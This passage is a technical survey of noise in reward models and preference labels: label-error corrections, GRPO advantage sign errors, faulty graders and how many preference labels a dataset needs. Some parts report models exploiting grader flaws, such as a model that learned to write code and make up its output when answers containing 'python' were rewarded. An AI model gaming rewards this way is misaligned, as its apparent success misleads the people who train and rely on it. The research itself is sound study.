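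Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found an even weaker signal with two models that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary answers, the difference between the two models' scores had a correlation of −0.05 with quality, as measured by a larger reward model. On answers written to make the two models disagree, the correlation was −0.70. Lowering an answer's reward because the models disagree, as some training methods do, may therefore mostly add noise on ordinary answers. However, the experiment measured the quality of single answers rather than mistakes in ranking. Two models can agree that an answer is poor, so their disagreement could still correlate more strongly with ranking errors than with quality.

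Models can agree on a mistake because they learned from the same evidence. If the labels on some kind of answer happen to favour the worse option, most models trained on them will learn the wrong sign for the reward difference. If the raters prefer longer answers, each new sample of their labels will contain the same bias. Models that start from the same language model also share its blind spots. For example, two reward models that cannot check a calculation may both prefer the answer with the more confident explanation.

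Separate training data removes only the first of these causes. Formenti and colleagues' five models shared no training prompts, and each was right on 74% to 75% of the test pairs. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 89% of the time. The average of their predictions was right 75.7% of the time, hardly better than a single model. Some of this shared error may come from the test labels, because each pair had only one AI label. If that label was wrong, five correct models would all appear to be mistaken.

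A developer who wants to find shared mistakes needs models with different origins, or a deliberate search. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. More than 80% of these attacks succeeded against three large reward models that performed well on RewardBench. Some of the successful answers had no punctuation, and some had random text in the middle. A random sample of ordinary answers would rarely contain such cases, so a low confident false rate on a standard test set does not rule them out. The search cannot find a mistake that both models make.

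### Accuracy when the test labels are wrong

All these tests compare predictions with labels, and some labels favour the worse answer. Let a be the share of pairs that the model really ranks correctly and e the share of wrong test labels. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

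If 25% of the labels are wrong, a measured accuracy of 70% means a true accuracy of 90%, and even a perfect model would score only 75%. Correcting for the wrong labels also magnifies sampling error. On 1,000 test pairs, the 95% interval around 70% is about 3 percentage points either way before the correction and about 6 points after it.

But the errors are seldom independent across pairs. Close pairs are hard for judges and reward models alike. Suppose half the test pairs are so close that both the labels and the predictions are coin tosses, while the labels on the other half are always right:

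| Test pairs | Wrong labels | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very close half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Clear half | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| All | 25% | 70% | 70% |

Again, 25% of labels are wrong and the measured accuracy is 70%, but now the true accuracy is also 70%. The correction would have raised the estimate to 90%. All the wrong labels were in the close half, where they did not lower the score because a coin toss matches any label half the time.

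The error is smaller but still serious for the earlier equal mix of gaps of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2, where about 30% of single labels are wrong. On those pairs, the linear model with a standard error of 0.63 has a measured accuracy of 67%. The correction raises this to 93%, but the true accuracy is 84%. The model and the judges make their mistakes independently on each pair, and the correction fails only because some pairs are harder than others.

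A bias that the model shares with the test labels can raise its measured accuracy above its true accuracy. If the same hurried raters label the training and test data, a model that learns their preference for long answers will score higher because of it.

Collecting several labels for each test pair lets a developer estimate accuracy separately for close and clear pairs, and give more weight to mistakes on the clear ones.

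Extra votes are most needed on pairs where the model appears confidently wrong. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts a reward gap of 2 for each of 1,000 test pairs, and each pair has a single label. About 119 labels will favour the other answer, making the model appear confidently wrong on those pairs. If five new judges vote on each of the 119, the majority will contradict the model on only about two. The original label should not count towards the new vote, because the developer chose these pairs for their labels' disagreement with the model.

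This check takes about 600 votes, far fewer than relabelling the whole test set. It misses pairs where the first label repeated the model's mistake by chance, which happens 12% of the time if the true gap is 2 in the opposite direction. A few hundred new votes on a random sample of the confident pairs where the label agreed with the model will show whether such mistakes are common.

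## From wrong scores to wrong updates

In training, a wrong score can give an answer's advantage the wrong sign or the wrong size.

### The chance of the right sign

Zheng and colleagues derive how often an answer's advantage has the right sign. Suppose a group has G answers, and the errors in their scores are independent and follow a normal curve centred on zero. Call the standard deviation of these errors the noise. The error in an answer's advantage is the error in its own score minus the group's average error. The answer's own error makes up 1/G of that average, so a share 1 − 1/G of it remains, and each of the other G − 1 errors contributes 1/G. As a multiple of the noise squared, the variance is therefore

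(1 − 1/G)² + (G − 1)/G² = 1 − 1/G

The sign is wrong if this error is larger than the answer's true distance from the group mean and points the other way. Hence:

P(right sign) = Φ(true distance from group mean / (noise × √(1 − 1/G)))

The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the true rewards divided by the variance of the errors. When the ratio is 1 and a group has eight answers, an answer one standard deviation from the mean gets the right sign 86% of the time. An answer a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean gets the right sign only 61% of the time.

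Most answers lie closer to the mean than one standard deviation, so the average answer does worse than 86%. To find the average, suppose the true rewards also follow a normal curve. Subtracting the group mean reduces the variance of the true rewards and that of the errors by the same factor, so the size of the group cancels out. Now plot each answer's true distance from the mean against its error, with each axis in units of its own standard deviation. The points form a round cloud that is equally dense in every direction. The sign is wrong in two opposite wedges of the cloud, each with an angle of arctan(1/√ratio), and together they take up this share of the circle:

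average share of wrong signs = arctan(1 / √(signal-to-noise ratio)) / π

The formula for pairs with normally distributed gaps has the same form. At a ratio of 1, each wedge spans 45 degrees, so 25% of the signs are wrong. The two middle columns below are for groups of eight.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Wrong sign, one standard deviation from the mean | Wrong sign, a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean | Wrong sign, average answer |
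|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30% | 45% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 43% | 30% |
| 1 | 14% | 39% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 35% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 30% | 15% |
| 9 | 0.07% | 21% | 10% |

Advantages with the wrong sign tend to be small. At a ratio of 1, they make up 25% of all advantages but only about 15% of the total absolute value.

Larger groups do not help. At a ratio of 1, an answer one standard deviation from the mean gets the right sign 88% of the time in a group of four and 84% in a group of 64. Extra answers make the mean more accurate, but they do not reduce the error in the answer's own score, and less of that error cancels in a larger group.

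Dividing the standard error of a predicted reward gap by √2 gives the noise in each answer's score. For the linear reward model with a standard error of 0.63, the noise is 0.45. If the true rewards of the answers to a prompt also have a standard deviation of 0.45, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1.

### How much presentation changes a judge's score

Zheng and colleagues also measured how stable AI judges are. They prepared 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each, which differed only in presentation, such as wording, formatting or the order in which the plan discussed the travellers. Three AI judges scored each version from 1 to 10.

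For medium and good plans for eight people, the variance between versions of the same plan averaged 1.10, compared with 0.42 when the judges scored an unchanged plan repeatedly. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, gave an unchanged plan the same score every time, so a developer who tested it only by repeating the question would have found no noise. But changing the order in which a plan discussed its three travellers could raise that judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave five orderings of the plan scores from 3.5 to 8.3.

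A noise variance of 1.10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.05 points. If the true quality of the plans in a training group had a standard deviation of 1 point, about 26% of the advantages would have the wrong sign.

Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the instability to judges changing how much weight they give each traveller. But in their measurements with Gemini-3-Flash, these changes explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in scores. Most of the rest must come from the judge's ratings of how well the plan suits each person.

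They consider their formula optimistic for three reasons. First, many answers are closer to the mean than one standard deviation, which the average in the table takes into account. Second, judges have systematic biases, such as a preference for long answers, which a formula for random noise cannot cover. Third, errors on answers to the same prompt are correlated. This reason is less convincing, because the part of an error that all the answers share cancels out. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 86% would rise to 93%.

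Correlated errors do harm when only some of the answers in a group share them. A judge that overrates long answers can flip several signs at once, all in favour of length.

### Small groups and graded rewards

Even with perfect scores, training compares each answer with only a few others sampled from the model. If the rewards are exact and mark each answer as right (1) or wrong (0), this small sample cannot flip a sign, because the group mean lies between 0 and 1, so a right answer is never below it and a wrong one is never above it. Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update for such a group always points from the average wrong answer towards the average right one.

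Chance affects the size of the update and can reduce it to zero. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight answers will contain no correct answer, so all the advantages are zero. Using solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoRPO* that the mean reward of a group of 4 to 16 answers falls below the model's true average about half the time, which inflates every advantage in the group. With graded rewards, an answer can then score between the group mean and the true average and get a positive advantage when it should get a negative one.

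The size of this problem follows from the same reasoning as before. An answer's advantage is positive if the answer beats the mean of the other G − 1 answers. If rewards follow a normal curve, the chance of a wrong sign relative to the true average is

Φ(−distance from true average × √(G − 1))

with the distance in standard deviations of the rewards. In a group of eight, this is 25% for an answer a quarter of a standard deviation from the average and 0.4% for one a full standard deviation away. Over all answers, it averages 11.5% in groups of eight, 8% in groups of sixteen and 4% in groups of 64.

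Larger groups reduce this error, but it matters little when the scores themselves are noisy. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, scoring noise alone gives 25% wrong signs. Sampling noise raises that to 27% in groups of eight and 26% in groups of sixteen.

Baselines that are too high and too low cancel out in the average update over many groups, at least when advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation. Garg and colleagues argue that the damage doesn't cancel out, because inflated advantages make the model settle too early on answers it already favours. Their method keeps the baseline from falling below a fixed standard of correctness. Models they trained with it on coding did better at mathematics than models trained with GRPO, and those trained on mathematics did better at coding. These results are only indirect evidence about sampling noise, because the method also changes how training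 treats failed answers.

Garg and colleagues also object to rewarding the best of a bad group. If four failed answers score −2, −2, −2 and −1, the last has an advantage of +0.75. This reinforces a failure when the goal is a correct solution, but the sign is right when the goal is to satisfy people's preferences, because the last answer is better than the others. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero that could separate success from failure.

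### Scoring unfinished solutions

Sampling noise is a bigger problem when developers want to reward the individual steps of a solution. To judge how promising an unfinished solution is, they can have the model complete it several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Every completion gets an exact mark, but the success rate is still an estimate. With eight completions each, an unfinished solution with a true success rate of 55% will do at least as well as one with a true rate of 60% about half the time. With 512 completions each, this still happens about 6% of the time.

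Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*, simulated groups of eight unfinished solutions with known success rates. They estimated each rate from sampled completions, compared the estimate with the group mean, and checked whether all eight advantages had the right sign. When the true rates were close together, the chance that all eight signs were right was below 50% even with 512 completions per solution. The signs were wrong most often for solutions with success rates near the group mean.

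Getting all eight signs right is a demanding standard. If each sign is right 91% of the time and the errors are independent, all eight will be right only 47% of the time. Most of the individual signs in the simulation may therefore have been correct.

Teng and colleagues also tested the method on model-written solutions. With eight completions, the signs for early steps were often right less than half the time. With 8,192, they were almost always right, and with about 512 or more, the method beat the usual practice of giving every step the reward of the whole answer. But this can take up to 1,000 times as much sampling, which is impractical in training.

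### Advantages of the wrong size

An advantage with the right sign can still be far too large. One cause is dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the noise is 0.2 on each of two prompts. The true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second, where the answers are nearly tied.

| | Clear differences | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 25 | 0.06 |
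| Wrong signs | 6% | 42% |
| Share of score variance due to noise | 4% | 94% |
| Typical advantage without division | 1.02 | 0.21 |
| Typical advantage with division | 1 | 1 |

Division raises the near-tied prompt's influence from about a fifth of the other prompt's to the same level, although nearly all the variation on the near-tied prompt is noise.

Division also enlarges the advantages of rare successes. When each answer is scored only as right or wrong, the advantage of a right answer is the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of sixteen answers. A single right answer has an advantage of 3.87, whereas each right answer in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Without division, these advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5.

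When only one of sixteen answers in a group is right, it may have been a lucky guess. On a question with four options, guessing would produce four right answers in sixteen on average. A group with only one has done worse than chance, yet its right answer gets the largest advantage possible in a group of that size. Wang and colleagues classify 56% of the problems in a mathematics training set as guessable, because the answers are short numbers or come from a small set. But for most of these problems, they estimate that a guess has less than a 5% chance of being right.

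To fix this, they gave all correct answers the same advantage, regardless of the mix of answers in the group. A small model trained this way averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO and 36.3% for DAPO. But on MATH-500, where guessing is difficult, it scored 53.6%, three points below GRPO.

A grader's mistake can produce the same large advantage. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, and the grader wrongly passes 5% of its answers. In 37% of groups of sixteen answers, exactly one wrong answer passes, and its advantage is 3.87.

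Picking the highest-scoring answer also gets sizes wrong, because it favours answers with positive errors. If rewards and errors both follow normal curves, the shrinkage formula for estimated gaps applies here too, and the answer's observed lead over the average is too large by a factor of

1 + noise variance / signal variance

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the scores exaggerate the best answer's advantage by a factor of 2. The highest-scoring of sixteen answers will appear to be 2.5 standard deviations of true reward above average but will be only about 1.25 above. Perfect scores would have found an answer 1.77 above average. If a developer builds DPO pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, the scores exaggerate the gap between them by the same factor.

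### Do wrong signs average out?

Training uses many thousands of answers, so fresh random errors in opposite directions largely cancel. If the errors in graded scores are centred on zero, the average advantage before division equals the true advantage.

When answers are marked right or wrong, random flips in the marks shrink the average update but keep its direction as long as the two error rates add up to less than one. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove that this noise multiplies the expected Dr. GRPO update by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The same factor determines the update's direction in *Rate or Fate?*. If a grader passes 10% of bad answers and fails 20% of good ones, the factor is 0.7.

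GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the marks, which flips also change, so the share of the expected update that remains depends on how often the model solves the question. With the same 10% and 20% error rates, 70% remains for a question the model solves half the time, but only 45% for one it solves 5% of the time. The noise therefore slows learning more on the harder question.

If the expected update shrinks to a fraction c of its original size while the random variation stays about the same, training must average over 1/c² times as many answers to find the direction equally reliably. That is about twice as many when c is 0.7, and 100 times as many when c is 0.1.

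El Mansouri and colleagues tested this by flipping exact marks at random. On primary-school mathematics problems, the small model Qwen3-0.6B, trained with Dr. GRPO, reached 74.3% accuracy with exact marks. Its accuracy fell to 69.4% when the grader passed 10% of wrong answers and failed 20% of right ones, and to 48.4% when those rates were 40% and 50%. On harder problems, with rates of 30% and 40%, Llama-3.2-3B lost almost no accuracy, while Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9%.

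Error rates this high do occur. When El Mansouri and colleagues converted the scores of existing reward models into pass-or-fail marks, one mathematics model passed only 2% of wrong answers but failed 39% of right ones. A code model passed 53% of wrong answers and failed 23% of right ones, for a factor of only 0.24.

Theorists disagree about whether noise also lowers the final accuracy of training. *Rate or Fate?* predicts the same final accuracy as with exact marks, while El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers it. Their model of training includes a common penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this penalty offsets a weaker reward signal sooner. The basic equations in *Rate or Fate?* omit the penalty.

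Even without the penalty, the delay can grow as training goes on. According to *Rate or Fate?*, the share of bad answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/time² with a perfect grader, but only 1/time if the grader marks some good answers as bad. Late in training, halving the remaining share then requires doubling the total training time, instead of multiplying it by 1.4.

### Errors that repeat

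A reward model misjudges similar answers in similar ways, so some of its errors repeat across updates. Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio is 1, and half of the error variance is independent across updates while the other half repeats. Averaging over many updates removes the independent half, which raises the ratio to 2 and lowers the share of wrong signs from 25% to 20%. More training on the same scores cannot lower it further.

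Training can also make repeated errors more common, because it favours whatever the reward model overrates. If a judge gives higher scores to plans that discuss a certain traveller first, a model can learn to discuss that traveller first.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared fresh and repeated errors by training two models to add and subtract decimals. With exact marks, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then introduced different kinds of mistakes into the grader:

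| Grader's mistakes | Result |
|---|---|
| Passes 20% of wrong answers at random, or fails 50% of right ones | Delay, similar final accuracy |
| Fails right answers that use a common format | Delay, similar final accuracy |
| Passes wrong answers that are close to the right number | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Passes any answer that contains "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising too early |
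| Passes any answer that contains "python" | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

Wrongly failing good answers did little lasting damage, because a model can learn to avoid whatever the grader rejects. When the grader failed every answer in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Wrongly passing bad answers was more dangerous. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every answer passed by about step 50, which left the model little to learn from.

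The two keywords had different effects because the model mostly went on calculating correctly after adding "Certainly", but with "python" it wrote computer code and then made up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the true advantage, before training, of the answers that contain a given phrase. Rewarding a common phrase made accuracy collapse if this average was negative, and usually only held accuracy back if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative average tended to disappear during training.

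The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right number causes fewer errors than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low. The factor from *Rate or Fate?* does not explain the collapse either. A grader whose only mistake is to pass bad answers has a factor of at least zero, so in the simple model with good and bad answers, training would at worst make no progress. That model leaves out the possibility that some kinds of bad answer become more common at the expense of good ones.

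Wrong reference answers also cause repeated errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes them from faults in the program that compares an answer with the reference. If the reference for a problem is wrong, even a perfect program will mark right answers to that problem wrong every time. The paper rechecks its deliberately wrong references because some that a weak model produces will be right by accident and, if left in, would make training look more robust to noise than it is.

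### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Some reward errors do no harm, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort them by their effect on how quickly the true reward rises:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| High score for a bad answer | Harmful: the model may learn to produce it |
| Middling score for a bad answer that is more common than the best one | Harmful: training can stall there |
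| Wrong score that is still below the model's average, for any answer except the best | Benign: training makes the answer rarer anyway |
| Wrong score for an answer that the model hardly ever writes | Benign: the answer barely affects the updates |
| Low score for a middling answer that is more common than the best one | Beneficial: training no longer stalls there |

The beneficial case is surprising because it involves a sign error. With exact rewards, a middling answer that is better than average gets a positive advantage, and the mistaken low score makes it negative. This can help because a common answer can otherwise gain probability faster than a rarer, better one. In Shang and colleagues' simplified model, the push on an answer equals its probability multiplied by its advantage. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a middling answer has a reward of 0.8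 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the best answer has an advantage of 1.44 and the middling one has an advantage of 1.24. The push on the middling answer is about 26 times as strong as on the best one.

The model may then give the middling answer almost every time, making the best answer so rare that training hardly reinforces it. Shang and colleagues prove that this can delay the shift to the best answer for an arbitrarily long time if that answer is rare enough at the start. If the middling answer gets a low score instead, probability moves directly to the best answer.

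The proofs cover a single prompt, a simple model type and exact average updates, but an experiment with a real language model showed a similar effect. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following only one could lead the model to learn just the easy one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. But in some cases, partial rewards worked where all-or-nothing rewards failed.

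An error that is harmless at the start of training may become harmful later. Shang and colleagues' guarantee for rare answers requires those answers to be exponentially rarer for longer training runs. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even when the grader's mistakes were very rare at first, because training can make the answers that exploit those mistakes common.

Shang and colleagues used their categories to improve the usual accuracy test for reward models. Their version does not penalise a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the language model's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the gains in true reward, which they estimated with another reward model. The new measure usually predicted these gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative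 in some settings.

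## Sizing a preference dataset

At a reward gap of 0.2, a developer needs hundreds of preference labels, or about a thousand, to learn which of two systems people prefer or which of two particular answers is better. Training a reward model to rank answers that nobody has labelled can take hundreds of thousands of labels at the same gap.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose judges see one answer from system A and one from system B to each of a series of prompts. In the long run, A wins a share 1/2 + m of the votes, where m is the preference margin. With n independent votes, the standard error of the observed share is about 1/(2√n). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed margin has to be more than 1.96 standard errors. It will pass this cut-off 90% of the time if the true margin lies another 1.28 standard errors above it, because a normal variable falls more than 1.28 standard deviations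 below its mean only 10% of the time. This gives:

m = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n)

n = 3.24² / (4m²) ≈ 2.63 / m²

Halving the margin, m, quadruples the number of labels needed, n. A developer who will release whichever system gets more votes needs only a majority that is usually right, not a significant result. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the margin has to be 1.645 standard errors, so n is about 0.68/m², roughly a quarter of the number needed for a significant result.

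| Reward gap | Preference margin | Labels for a significant result, 90% power | Labels for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1,060 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 175 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 49 | 13 |

Both formulas slightly overstate the number of observations needed at wide gaps, where votes vary less. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether language models favour their own medical answers, reports a planned sample of about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate, while the formula gives 117.

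These numbers leave out ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Wilson Lee, January 2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% in Chatbot Arena, rising to 21.1% for closely matched models. At the higher rate, collecting 1,060 votes that aren't ties takes about 1,340 comparisons.

### How many comparisons are too close to settle

Lee used the formula to check how often human evaluations are large enough. A margin of 0.10, or a 60 to 40 split, already requires 263 votes, so Lee counted the comparisons in four public datasets that were at least that close.

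| Dataset | What people compared | Comparisons | Margin of 0.10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Chatbots, on users' own prompts | 34 | 17.6% |
| MT-Bench | Chatbots, on a fixed set of prompts | 15 | 20% |
| Pick-a-Pic | Generated images | 5,016 | 14.2% |
| BigCodeArena | Computer programs that people could run | 66 | 41% |

The median margin among the close comparisons in Chatbot Arena was 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to detect. Lee concludes that an inconclusive evaluation often means too few votes rather than two equally good systems.

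The percentages are rough. The first two are based on only six and three comparisons, and all four are calculated from estimated margins. Pick-a-Pic and BigCodeArena include comparisons with as few as ten votes. With ten votes, a comparison whose true split is exactly even gets an estimated margin above 0.10 about a third of the time, so true near-ties could be more common than the table shows. The Chatbot Arena figure covers only pairs of models with at least 200 votes, and Lee believes pairs with a clear winner tend to get more votes.

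Lee also argues that a fixed set of prompts makes differences easier to detect, because results vary less from prompt to prompt. The median variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench. But almost no prompt in Chatbot Arena appears twice for the same two models, so nearly every prompt's win rate is 0 or 1, and the calculation counts ordinary disagreement between judges as a difference between prompts. The median margin was slightly smaller in MT-Bench, at 0.285 against 0.321. MT-Bench gave clearer results in samples of equal size, but the comparison included many more pairs of models from Chatbot Arena.

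### Spreading votes across prompts

Lee proves that concentrating votes on the prompts where the systems differ most can't substantially reduce the number of votes needed in the worst case. Unless a developer gives each type of prompt votes in proportion to how common it is, some type will get less than its share. If the whole difference between the systems lies in that type, detecting it will take more votes than it would under proportional allocation.

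When a few types of prompt account for most of the difference, a two-stage plan can do better. The developer first collects a few votes on every type, then collects the remaining votes on the types with the largest margins. Lee tested this plan by replaying old votes. In Chatbot Arena, where differences were spread widely, it did not help on average. In MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain coming from a few comparisons.

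The two-stage plan can also favor a system that people don't prefer overall. Suppose people prefer A by a margin of 0.2 on coding prompts, which make up a fifth of the total, and B by 0.08 on the rest. B wins overall by 0.024, but a developer who moves all the remaining votes to coding will see a clear win for A. To find out which system people prefer overall, the developer has to weight the margin on each type of prompt by how common that type is.

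### Why a pilot can mislead

Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In one of the paper's examples, a system wins 56% of 50 votes, so the estimated margin is 0.06. With that margin, the formula gives a required sample of about 731 votes, more than Chatbot Arena typically collects for a pair.

The standard error of a share based on 50 votes is about 0.07, which is larger than the observed margin. The 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 42% to 70%, so B may even be the better system. The study needs more than 6,500 votes if the true margin is 0.02, and 263 if it is 0.10.

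This problem gets worse if a developer goes ahead only when a 50-vote pilot is significant, which takes at least 33 votes for one side. The estimated margin is then at least 0.16, so the formula gives a sample size of at most 103 votes. If the true margin is 0.05, a study with 103 votes has about 17% power instead of the planned 90%. A pilot is more useful for measuring quantities that don't depend on which side is ahead, such as the tie rate and how often judges agree. The margin in the formula should be the smallest one that matters to the developer.

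### Settling one pair

The same formulas apply when all the votes concern a single pair of answers. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate how many repeated labels it takes to estimate, within 10 percentage points, the share of people who prefer one answer. For shares between 30% and 70%, it takes from 28 labels at 75% confidence to 97 at 95% confidence. They call this workload unacceptable for a whole dataset. At 95% confidence, 10,000 evenly split pairs would need 970,000 labels.

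Even with 97 votes on a pair, the majority gets the direction wrong about 16% of the time when the reward gap is 0.2. It makes sense to collect this many votes only for pairs where a mistake would have serious consequences, or for a small test set.

### Training a reward model

A reward model needs far more labels in total but far fewer for each pair it ranks. In a linear model with d features, the standard error of a predicted gap is about √(4d/n) after training on n pairs with one label each. For at most 5% of predictions to have the wrong sign at a given gap, that gap has to be 1.645 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

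n = 4d × 1.645² / gap² ≈ 10.8 × d / gap²

The table uses 1,000 features. For other error rates, 1.28 or 2.33 takes the place of 1.645.

| Reward gap | Pairs for 10% wrong signs | Pairs for 5% | Pairs for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 164,000 | 271,000 | 541,000 |
| 0.5 | 26,000 | 43,000 | 87,000 |
| 1 | 6,600 | 11,000 | 22,000 |

At a gap of 0.2 and a 5% error rate, the dataset needs about 270 pairs per feature, which is also the number of votes needed to rank a single pair. But the model can then rank any number of new pairs.

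The figures rest on two optimistic assumptions. If the gaps between answers in the training pairs vary as much as Anthropic's 63% agreement rate implies, each label carries less information, and the number of labels needed rises by about a third. If the answers to be ranked differ twice as much as those in the training data, the number needed quadruples.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes typical datasets of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs, which cost $2 to $5 per comparison. At those prices, 271,000 comparisons would cost between $0.5 million and $1.4 million. An AI judge costs about a tenth as much. Some current datasets are smaller. *RightDiff* (2026) started with about 109,000 public pairs but used only 50,000 in the first stage of training and 5,000 in the second.

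### Learning curves

For deep networks, where d has no obvious value, developers can measure the benefit of more data directly. They shuffle the prompts and train separate models on the first eighth, the first quarter, the first half and the full set. Testing every model on the same held-out pairs gives a learning curve. Repeating this with a few different shuffles shows how much of the curve is due to chance.

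Published estimates of how much additional preference data helps vary a lot. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from the early summarisation project that each doubling of the data added 1.1% to accuracy, up to 65,000 pairs, while another model was still improving at 2.9 million. In Shen and colleagues' own experiments, doubling the data from PKU-SafeRLHF brought average gains of 2.4% to 4.7%, with larger models gaining less.

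These curves used test pairs from the same source as the training data. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. Shen and colleagues report that training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF worked better than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, so the relevance of the data can matter more than its size. Liu and colleagues came to a similar view after a reward model trained on nearly all the popular public datasets combined did worse than one trained on their own, more carefully selected data.

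A model can still be improving when its curve is flat, because test labels on close pairs are nearly random and hide most of the improvement there. If the model's accuracy at a gap of 0.2 rises by 10 percentage points, its agreement with single labels rises by only 1 point. At a gap of 2, the same improvement raises agreement by 7.6 points.

A more sensitive method is to train two models on separate halves of the data and compare their predicted gaps. Suppose each half has 10,000 pairs and the difference between the two predictions has a standard deviation of 0.9. If their errors are independent, each model has a standard error of 0.9/√2, or 0.64. In the linear formula, this corresponds to about 1,000 features, which the developer can use to estimate the n needed for a smaller error. A deep network may not follow the formula, but the developer can check this by repeating the comparison with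 5,000 pairs in each half. If each model's standard error is then about 0.9, the error is falling in proportion to 1/√n, as the formula assumes.

To find mistakes that both models make, the developer still needs held-out pairs with several labels each.

### What theory adds

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a lower limit on the share of gaps whose sign a reward model gets right, without assuming that the model is linear. Their starting point is that a predicted gap can have the wrong sign only if its error is larger than the true gap. It follows that, for any cut-off k,

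share of correct signs ≥ share of pairs with a gap of at least k − average squared error / k²

They then show that the average squared error depends on the number of pairs, the complexity of the model and a quantity they call connectivity. Connectivity is high when the training comparisons reveal a lot about the differences the model will later judge. In a linear model, it is set by the combination of features on which the training data are least informative.

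The guarantee is too loose for choosing a dataset size. If every reward difference is 1 and the standard error is 0.61, it ensures only 63% correct signs, while assuming normally distributed errors gives 95%. The full version of the guarantee also contains an unknown constant.

A simulation by Pukdee and colleagues suggests that real learning can be slow too. They trained a small neural network on artificial preferences among 16 items. The typical error in its scores was 0.24 with 128 comparisons, 0.19 with 2,048 and 0.10 with 131,072. A thousandfold increase in data reduced the error by a factor of about 2.5, whereas the linear formula predicts a factor of 32. When they changed the preferences so that no set of rewards could reproduce them, the predicted probabilities were still wrong by an average of 6.6 percentage points with 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points for ordinary Bradley-Terry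 preferences.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, with new labels from a strong reward model. Accuracy was 74.0% for the model trained on HH-RLHF, 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 78.4% for SHP and 82.2% for UltraFeedback. Closing a gap of 8 points by adding data would take two to seven doublings at the gains per doubling that Shen and colleagues report. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the differences to connectivity and the size of the reward gaps, but four datasets are too few to separate the two. The model trained on UltraFeedback would also be expected to do best when tested on UltraFeedback.

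### New pairs or repeated labels

With 30,000 labels, a developer could label 30,000 pairs once, 10,000 pairs three times or 3,000 pairs ten times. In a linear model, repeats are less wasteful than they might seem, because a vote provides the same information about the weights whether or not the pair already has one. The loss comes from having fewer different pairs. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution, N pairs with k labels each give

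variance of a predicted gap ≈ (4/k) × d / (N − d − 1)

This assumes that the features account for the whole reward gap. Real features miss part of it, and that part is the same for every vote on a pair, so collecting more votes on the same pair doesn't average it out. If the missing part has a standard deviation of 1, then 4/k in the formula becomes roughly 4/k + 1. The table gives the resulting standard errors for 1,000 features. The last column covers only the part of the gap that the features can capture.

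| Labels per pair | Different pairs | Standard error, complete features | Standard error, incomplete features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

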